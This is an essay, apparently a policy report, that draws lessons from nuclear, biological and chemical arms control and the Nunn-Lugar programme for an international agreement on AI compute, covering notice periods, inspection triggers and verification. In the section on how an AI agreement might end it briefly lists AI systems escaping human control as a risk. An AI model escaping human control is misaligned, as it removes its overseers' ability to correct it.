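In all three cases, governments chose to leave the treaty or let it lapse while knowing roughly what the other side was doing. Detection of the 9M729 was slow, and monitoring got worse after 2023, but better instruments would not have changed Bush's decision or produced an answer to Putin's offer. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Its categories are rough, since it lists SALT among the inspected agreements, but the decline came while satellites and sensors were improving.

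Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States in an arms race. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they can hold, so the number of deployed warheads could multiply again without either country building new silos.

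China may be slightly more open to limits than before. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's statement before the Shenzhen summit omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. Trump said that Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that all three countries could voluntarily stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, a number China is unlikely to reach. Satellites could check such a promise fairly well, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

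### How an AI agreement might end

Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier agreements or treaty systems, including START, the ABM Treaty, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None specified the conditions under which the agreement would have achieved its purpose and could safely end. Most of their exit terms cover a state that wants to leave early. The arms treaties typically let a state leave after a notice period if it cites extraordinary events, as the NPT does. The ABM Treaty and START required six months' notice, and New START required three. Many governments still dispute that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid.

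An AI agreement would need a planned way to end, because keeping a limit for too long would deprive its members of the benefits of safer, more capable systems. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China accepting a five-year cap on training compute while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control, and the members would have to approve them. If the members could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

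This gives researchers time to learn what safe development requires before governments commit themselves to a test. But the cap also disappears if the members fail to act. New START's limits lapsed in much the same way, while one government left an offer unanswered. If the cap instead stayed until every member agreed to lift it, any one member could block progress indefinitely, and fewer governments would sign. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limit to expire could spend its last years preparing for a rush.

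### Testing the four-month notice

Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Finke chooses four months because developers have completed one frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months.

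The calculation leaves out some of the delays. Let D be the outsider's construction time, t the time members need to notice and decide, N the notice period, and S any preparation they still have to do afterwards. If the training runs then take equally long, the members finish no later than the outsider only if

t + N + S ≤ D

Four months is the longest notice period that could work against the fastest builder, and it leaves no margin for delay. With construction time (D) and notice (N) both at four months, t and S must be zero. The members would have to spot the project on its first day, give notice at once and have a larger data centre ready when the notice ended. If spotting the project and deciding to give notice took two months, the notice could last no more than two. If construction took 12 months, a four-month notice would leave eight months for everything else.

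The outsider could be faster still. xAI said it fitted out its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, though it used an existing factory building. A country that rented capacity in a finished data centre would need no construction time. Better algorithms would also let it match today's models with a smaller facility. But an outsider training at the limit with methods no better than the members' could at best match them, so a short delay might do the members little harm.

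Finke's scenario also leaves out the case of a member that wants to leave the agreement to race ahead. The other members would then want a long notice period, to give them time to negotiate or prepare. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, six months' notice was ample, because missile defences take years to build. An AI developer could buy chips and prepare a site before its government gave notice, then start training when the notice period ended. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a few months' head start could matter a great deal.

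A treaty could set a short notice period for withdrawal when members confirm that an outsider is building advanced AI, and a longer one for any other withdrawal. Members would also need to report large data centres and chip purchases while the treaty is in force, because a notice period gives little warning if a member prepares before announcing its withdrawal.

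## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: one without inspectors, one with them

The missile treaties covered weapons that belonged to governments and were large enough to photograph from orbit. Biological and chemical weapons can be made with equipment and chemicals that private companies use every day. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce vaccine or anthrax, and some ingredients of nerve agents also go into pesticides. A separate treaty bans each kind of weapon completely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague.

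### Nixon's decision of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He warned in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) that they could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. Research would continue only for defence, such as immunisation. He kept the country's chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first.

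The United States gave up little by doing this, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons appealed mainly to poorer states because they were cheap. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

Moscow had no way to check that the American programme had ended. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) recounts that American agencies used a double agent to pass on claims that it was continuing in secret. Officials stopped this deception in mid-1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected Soviet policy, though the Central Committee papers he obtained don't mention it.

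### The Soviet programme

Nixon also backed a British draft treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing specific germs, so the same flask of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The final treaty had no on-site verification. Leitenberg says the British draft included it, but historians disagree about whether it did.

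The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of which belonged to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

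*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of earlier security agreements' lessons for AI, puts Biopreparat's workforce at more than 50,000 and repeats a claim that Soviet engineers prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead, only of bomber-carried weapons that could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

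In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to send investigators. The clearest evidence of a Soviet biological weapons program came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed him to the West in 1992. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994, according to the arms control scholar Raymond Zilinskas.

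American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it while he was denying it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid later opened many of the civilian sites to outsiders, but three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

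### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the 218-page draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no changes could save it. He argued mainly, in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that nobody could compile a useful list of sites. Chemical weapon ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, with equipment that inspectors can recognise. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.

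Mahley also argued that inspections would endanger honest companies. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the way its ordinary equipment is arranged can show why it is efficient. A rival could make a false allegation and force a company to choose between exposing its secrets and remaining under suspicion. He had similar fears for American research on defence against biological weapons.

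According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, only the United States opposed the text at that session. The article also quotes Elisa Harris, a former Clinton administration official, who said that her government would have "embraced" the protocol. That December, American delegates demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate about an hour before a review conference closed, according to Frontline's *Verification woes*.

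In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to treat small quantities of germs as automatically legal and to bar evidence from defectors. Iran, China and others wanted to dismantle Western export controls. The group decided by consensus, so any of them could have blocked a text. On Ward's account, a strong protocol was unlikely in 2001. A modest one could still have had some value, since even partial declarations would have given investigators something to compare with other evidence.

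The idea of an inspectorate has survived. Kazakhstan (2024) circulated a draft for an International Agency for Biological Security whose tasks would include verification.

### How the chemical inspectorate works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states. Like the biological treaty, it defines what is banned by intended use, so it covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon. It also sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, so that inspectors can concentrate on the most dangerous.

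| Category | Example | When routine inspection applies | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no civilian uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Any permitted production site; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total | 24 to 72 hours |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Above 10 tonnes a year for most of the list | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large civilian uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
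| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

Companies report their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit a selection of plants to compare the reports with the equipment and records, and to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. These visits are routine and require no accusation. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 of them a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were eligible, so most plants can expect a visit only rarely.

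Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and in the late 1980s several governments rehearsed inspections at working factories. The companies wanted to separate their business from chemical warfare and to limit what inspectors could see or take away. The treaty has an annex on confidentiality, and for plants that are inspected repeatedly, the OPCW can agree in advance which areas and records inspectors need. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which hides the sample's other contents.

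The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. American producers stood to lose export sales if their government stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to approve it in 1997. The Senate agreed but attached a condition that no sample may leave the United States for analysis.

### The inspection nobody has requested

If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects a violation at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, it can request a challenge inspection. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and can't refuse them. The host can still cover sensitive equipment, shut down computers and negotiate which rooms they enter. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban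 treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the approval of that treaty's own council.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". The OPCW's members still require it to stay ready to conduct an inspection, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) repeats that standing instruction.

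A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it learned of the suspicious site. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they cleared it, and it may demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Other procedures also reduced the need for a challenge inspection. In Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions to investigate reported attacks, and a separate team questioned officials about gaps in the country's declaration.

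### Stockpiles destroyed, and chemicals still used

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. With that, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. This figure does not include weapons that states hid. No other treaty has removed so many weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

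Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared. In 2020 OPCW investigators blamed Syrian forces for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, while Russia used its Security Council veto to block stronger measures against the Syrian government.

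After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search for the hidden weapons. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria destroyed 42 of them in August 2026 and has regained its rights, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. As in Iraq in 1991, inspectors got full access only after the government that had deceived them lost a war.

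Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017. The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026) accuses it of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and probably again in 2024. It also accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops, which the treaty forbids in war. Russia denies these charges and makes its own against Ukraine. The newspaper Izvestia reported in November 2026 that Moscow hoped for a visit by OPCW experts in 2027. Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, but this is a mild penalty, and Russia can veto sanctions at the UN Security Council.

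The OPCW is also short of money. Its director-general has warned that late payments, above all by the United States, could force it to cut core work, including missions to Syria (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

### Which treaty would an AI agreement resemble?

By Mahley's test, whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement depends on what it limits. The largest data centres resemble the chemical plants he described, because relatively few companies can afford them and their power supply and cooling equipment make them recognisable. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on very large training runs through declarations and routine inspections, with the closest attention to the biggest sites. Model weights are more like germs, because anyone with one copy can make more and use them in an ordinary building. A ban on dangerous uses of AI, without a limit on large-scale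 training, would leave inspectors with far too many places to check.

Even in a large data centre, inspectors would have a harder job than at a chemical plant, because chemical analysis can detect sarin, while the same chips can train a medical model or a model for cyberattacks. Lists of what is controlled would also go out of date faster than they do for chemicals. The OPCW's members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in England.

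*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, cites the biological treaty as a reason to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It argues that an honest signatory would hold back while a dishonest one continued in secret, and that outsiders cannot tell a compliant AI programme from a cheating one. The Soviet programme supports the claim about dishonest signatories. The claim about outsiders is too broad, because a very large undeclared training run would need chips and electricity that other states might notice.

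The United States also lost less through Soviet cheating than the comparison suggests, since Nixon had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed. Governments want advanced AI much more than Nixon wanted biological weapons, so an honest party would lose more under an unverified limit on AI.

### A trigger in place of an accuser

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden, have proposed a way round governments' reluctance to accuse each other. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, reports the results of a workshop held in April 2026 and examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an international organisation's inspectors in 47 percent of cases. International organisations were also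 eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

One proposal is to create a new body with the OPCW's institutional structure and close contact with industry. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that developers chose to share. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would also go where a state requested it or the data looked abnormal. Certain anomalies in the compute data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so a violator with a powerful ally could no longer rely on other states being afraid to accuse it.

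Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the trigger for an inspection. If member governments set it, each will want a threshold that its own developers can stay below. If technical staff set it, a few officials could send inspectors into an American or Chinese company's most valuable building, and neither government is likely to grant them that power. Governments could instead approve a rule before anyone knows which site it will affect, let the staff adjust it within fixed limits, and, as in the chemical treaty, allow a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection.

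That arrangement would make political protection harder but not impossible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect some of the monitoring to remain under national control, so a government could withhold or alter the data that would set off an alarm. Publishing the rule would let developers plan their work to stay just within it, while keeping it secret would make accusations of bias hard to answer.

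### What a false alarm would cost

Existing methods are not accurate enough for an automatic trigger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring alone mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

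Suppose an agency checks 1,000 data centres every month and 10 of them are breaking the rules. If its test catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites, the agency will get nine or ten correct alarms and about 50 false ones each month. Over a year it would get almost 600 false alarms, more than twice the number of industry inspections the OPCW carries out annually. To get only about one false alarm a month, it would need a test that wrongly flags just one compliant site in 1,000. Repeating the test would help only if its mistakes were random, and a site running a climate model that resembles AI training would probably be flagged month after month. The test would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, which may use the same chips in much the same way.

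Each false alarm that led to an inspection would expose an innocent company to the harm Mahley described. The chemical treaty discourages careless inspection requests by letting the Executive Council consider charging the accuser if a request is abusive. An automatic trigger has no accuser to charge, so the agency would have to pay for its mistakes, perhaps through a compensation fund. A hostile government could also stage suspicious activity at harmless sites until the agency raised its threshold or members stopped taking alarms seriously.

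An alarm could first lead to a confidential question to the operator, who would have a few days to explain the anomaly and show supporting records. Inspectors would visit only if the explanation failed, and they could start with electricity meters and job logs before asking for access to code or weights. Asking first would spare most innocent companies a visit but would give a guilty one time to stop the run and delete evidence. The operator would therefore have to preserve its records from the moment the question arrived, ideally with a copy it could not alter.

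A trigger also works only where the agency has data. It could miss a secret data centre with its own power station, or a forbidden run divided among many small sites. The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light mainly because insiders talked, and Russia later tried to keep evidence from insiders out of the protocol. An AI agreement that relied on automatic triggers would still need a safe way for employees to report violations and a rule that let inspectors act on those reports.

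## The Nunn-Lugar programme: paying a former enemy to secure and destroy its weapons

In 1991, after decades of worrying about Soviet strength, American officials began to worry about Soviet weakness. In August, senior Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest for three days in a failed coup, and for a time nobody abroad could be sure who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had about 30,000 warheads, more than 11,000 of them on long-range missiles and bombers in four republics that would soon be separate countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. As the economy collapsed, many weapons scientists went unpaid for months at a time.

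Theft was a real danger. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time over several months. The plant recorded the missing material as normal processing losses. Police caught him by chance, while arresting acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

### How the law passed

Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow around the time of the coup and came home alarmed. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending part of the defence budget on Soviet nuclear security and humanitarian aid. Polls showed that Americans opposed aid to the Soviet Union, and the two men had to withdraw their bill.

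Nunn then turned to Richard Lugar, a Republican senator he knew from a committee on weapons proliferation run by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation. Since the early 1980s Carnegie had paid for American and Soviet scholars to meet to discuss preventing nuclear war. It also supported researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution. One of them, the physicist Ashton Carter, had just co-written a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. On 21 November 1991 he presented it to senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment that month by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

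The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help destroy Soviet weapons, store and move them safely, and stop them from spreading. Opponents called this foreign aid, while supporters presented it as defence spending. *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a 2012 history written for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator Joe Biden's claim that Americans would be "assisting ourselves".

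### The cuts of autumn 1991

Bush had already acted on his own. Tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, worried him most because they were small and widely scattered. A treaty would have taken too long to negotiate, so his aides drew up a package of American cuts in about three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*.

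On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with cuts that largely matched. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush had taken up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps in January 1992.

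By May 1992 the last tactical weapons in the other republics had gone to Russia. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut the country has made in so short a time.

*Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) describes the promises as politically but not legally binding, and impossible to verify. American officials later said that Russia had not fully carried out its side. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) still recommends the method for periods when a formal treaty has little chance, because a president can use it without asking the legislature. The method also suited weapons that neither side much wanted any more. With Soviet troops leaving eastern Europe, the American army had little use for nuclear shells with a range of only a few dozen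 kilometres.

### Equipment, contractors and access

Nunn-Lugar spending began slowly, and the Pentagon spent little of the first year's $400 million that year. Before the United States could spend anything in a country, it needed an "umbrella agreement" there on matters such as customs duties, the legal protection of American staff and who would pay for accidents. Several American agencies also had to coordinate their plans.

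Most of the help arrived as equipment and services. American contractors, often working with local firms, cut up missiles and filled in silos. The United States supplied better railway wagons, armoured blankets to protect warheads on trains, and more than 26,000 containers for uranium and plutonium. American officials could later inspect the equipment to check that recipients were using it as agreed. The law also required the president to certify that each country met conditions such as obeying its arms control agreements, though Congress later let him waive the conditions. Russia failed certification for the 2002 budget year, partly because Washington doubted its declaration of chemical weapons.

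The Department of Energy improved the security of nuclear materials in two stages. It began with quick improvements, such as stronger doors, locks and fences, and then fitted alarms and electronic access controls designed for each building. By September 2007 it had finished work on 193 buildings, nearly 90 percent of those on its list.

Science centres in Moscow and Kyiv gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. The results are hard to judge because paying a scientist's salary didn't reveal what else that scientist was doing.

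The programme cost little compared with the American defence budget. The Pentagon's share was usually between $300 million and $500 million a year. By 2012, Congress had provided more than $13 billion across all the agencies involved, an average of about $620 million a year.

### Removing the warheads from three new countries

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised in May 1992 to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus had 81 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Ukraine about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

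Ukraine bargained longest because many members of its parliament feared Russia and wanted something in return for the weapons. Under a deal signed with the United States and Russia in January 1994, Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia and received nuclear power station fuel made with uranium from Russian weapons. The United States also paid to remove missiles and silos. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration believed its aid had helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up their weapons. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

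Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from a Soviet submarine project, in a factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk behind a door with an old padlock. This was enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The Kazakh government told American diplomats about the uranium. In an operation called Project Sapphire, an American team spent several weeks in the autumn of 1994 packing it. The US Air Force flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it on to the Y-12 nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The United States paid for the uranium with cash and aid.

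### What the official tallies count

The final scorecard for Russia and the other recipients covers the period up to 31 May 2013. Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives these figures, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has also published:

| | Held in about 1994 | Dealt with by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
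| Long-range land-based missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The programme had deactivated 82 percent of the warheads it had targeted, or 57 percent of the number held in 1994. Deactivating a warhead meant taking it off its missile or bomber. Russia could then store or dismantle it, and Americans could not watch that work.

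The tallies also include weapons that Russia had to eliminate anyway under START, so some of the dismantling the programme paid for might have happened without it. But Russia could barely pay its soldiers in the mid-1990s, and without help it would probably have dismantled its missiles more slowly and with less care. The tallies leave out the thefts that better locks prevented, because nobody can count them.

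### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

A separate deal got rid of far more bomb material. Under a February 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it to the United States for use in power stations. That was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each.

Russian plants mixed each kilogram of weapon uranium, at about 90 percent uranium-235, with uranium at about 1.5 percent. To get reactor fuel at 4.4 percent, they needed x kilograms of the weaker uranium, where

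(0.90 + 0.015x) / (1 + x) = 0.044

This gives x of about 29.5, so one kilogram of warhead uranium made about 30.5 kilograms of fuel. American monitors visited the plants and fitted instruments to the pipes where the uranium was mixed.

The last shipment left Russia in late 2013. By then the fuel had supplied about a tenth of American electricity for two decades, and Russia had earned about $17 billion, more than the United States had spent on all its threat reduction programmes in the region. American power companies paid for the fuel because they needed it, so the deal didn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. Arguments over price still interrupted deliveries in the late 1990s.

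### Failures

Russia's retired missiles left behind large amounts of heptyl, a toxic rocket fuel. The Pentagon agreed to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk to turn 30,000 tonnes of it into industrial solvent, and signed a contract in 1995. In February 2002, after the plant had been built at a cost of nearly $100 million, Russia told the Pentagon that it had used the fuel to launch civilian rockets. The heptyl was gone, as intended, but the plant had no fuel to process. The Pentagon had no firm commitment from Russia to deliver it.

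It spent almost as much designing a plant at Votkinsk to dispose of solid-fuel rocket motors. Local opposition stopped the project before construction began. The two failures cost almost $200 million, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report from Congress's auditors. The Pentagon managed the programme more strictly afterwards.

A plant at Shchuch'ye for destroying nerve agents eventually worked, and by May 2013 it had destroyed about 4,130 of a planned 5,480 tonnes. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) found that the plant's estimated cost had risen from about $750 million to more than $1 billion and that its opening had slipped from 2006 to 2009. Congress had blocked money for the plant for two years because many House members thought that Russia's chemical weapons were mainly a danger to Russians.

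In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for more than 4,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. They spent years arguing about who would be liable for accidents and which reactors Russia could use. President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in 2016, before most of the plutonium had been disposed of.

### Closed doors

Access to Russian sites caused more trouble than funding did. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead stores, but the Russian defence ministry insisted on putting it up itself and made little progress. The Pentagon also bought alarm systems that it could not install because Russia would not let Americans inside. An agreement in February 2003 gave the Americans some access, and the two countries finished the planned work by the end of 2008.

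The two sides sometimes found ways around access restrictions. At some weapons plants, American engineers used photographs and diagrams to plan security improvements without visiting. But the United States spent about $400 million on a plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals, and the two countries never agreed on a way to confirm that the material came from dismantled warheads. The store began to fill in July 2006. Russia also kept Americans out of military laboratories that had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme.

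Russian officials were understandably secretive, because someone who studies a weapons store's fences and alarms to improve them also learns how to get past them.

### Did American money pay for new Russian missiles?

From the first debate in 1991, opponents argued that aid would let Moscow spend its own money on new weapons. Donald Rumsfeld raised the same worry in 2001, at his confirmation hearing as defence secretary. Russia did begin deploying a new long-range missile, the Topol-M, in the late 1990s.

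Sending equipment instead of cash doesn't fully answer this, because if someone else pays for your fence, you can spend the price of the fence on something else. How much money the aid freed depends on how much Russia would have spent without it. If Russia would have left the work undone, the aid freed nothing. But if the United States provided $400 million in a year, and Russia would otherwise have paid for a quarter of the same work, the aid freed $100 million.

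In the 1990s the opponents' argument was probably weaker for guards, locks and fences, which Russia had badly neglected. It was stronger for missiles that Russia had promised to destroy under START, and it grew stronger as Russia's oil revenue rose after 2000.

Russia's recovery also helped to end the programme there. The Russian government had come to resent an agreement that treated it as a recipient of aid and made it liable for nearly all accidents. It let the agreement expire in June 2013, and a narrower one took its place. Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 made cooperation harder to continue, and late that year Russia told American officials it would refuse most further help with securing its nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* described cooperation in 2015 as having "nearly stopped". The United States moved the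 programme's work to other parts of the world, and by the 2016 budget nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon's request for the programme was for biological security.

### What Ukraine's assurances were worth

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with Ukraine as it joined the NPT. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar documents.

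Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but American negotiators offered only "assurances" because they did not want to commit the United States to fight for Ukraine as it would for a NATO ally. The memorandum's only procedure for disputes was consultation among the parties. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine asked for consultations, and the Russian foreign minister did not attend. Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum required neither. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

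Many Ukrainians now regard giving up the weapons as a mistake, though it is less clear that Ukraine could have kept them. It lacked the launch codes and the means to replace ageing warheads, and it would have lost Western aid and recognition when its economy was collapsing. But Ukraine had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles, and its engineers might in time have taken control of the warheads. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day attack.

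The step-by-step exchange of fuel and money for warheads mostly worked. The open-ended promise failed because Ukraine had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke it. A government asked to give up its own frontier models in return for permanent access to someone else's would face the same risk. It would be safer to give up capability in stages and receive something at each stage that the other side could not later take back.

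### Helping a rival make its AI safer

The idea of helping a rival with nuclear safety predates Nunn-Lugar. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a weapon fired by a rogue Soviet officer would have endangered Americans. They described the idea openly so that Moscow would hear of it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the case to suggest that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer.

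In a 2024 article on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when such help succeeds. As Hatz summarises it, the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. A simple idea can be shared in a speech or a document, and the recipient's engineers can build their own version without either side showing the other its weapons. With a complex system, engineers from both sides usually need to work together, because much of what they know comes from practice and depends on the equipment they are protecting. Each side therefore risks revealing secrets. The Nunn-Lugar record fits this well, since Russia accepted containers and fencing years before it let Americans into the buildings where alarms had to be installed.

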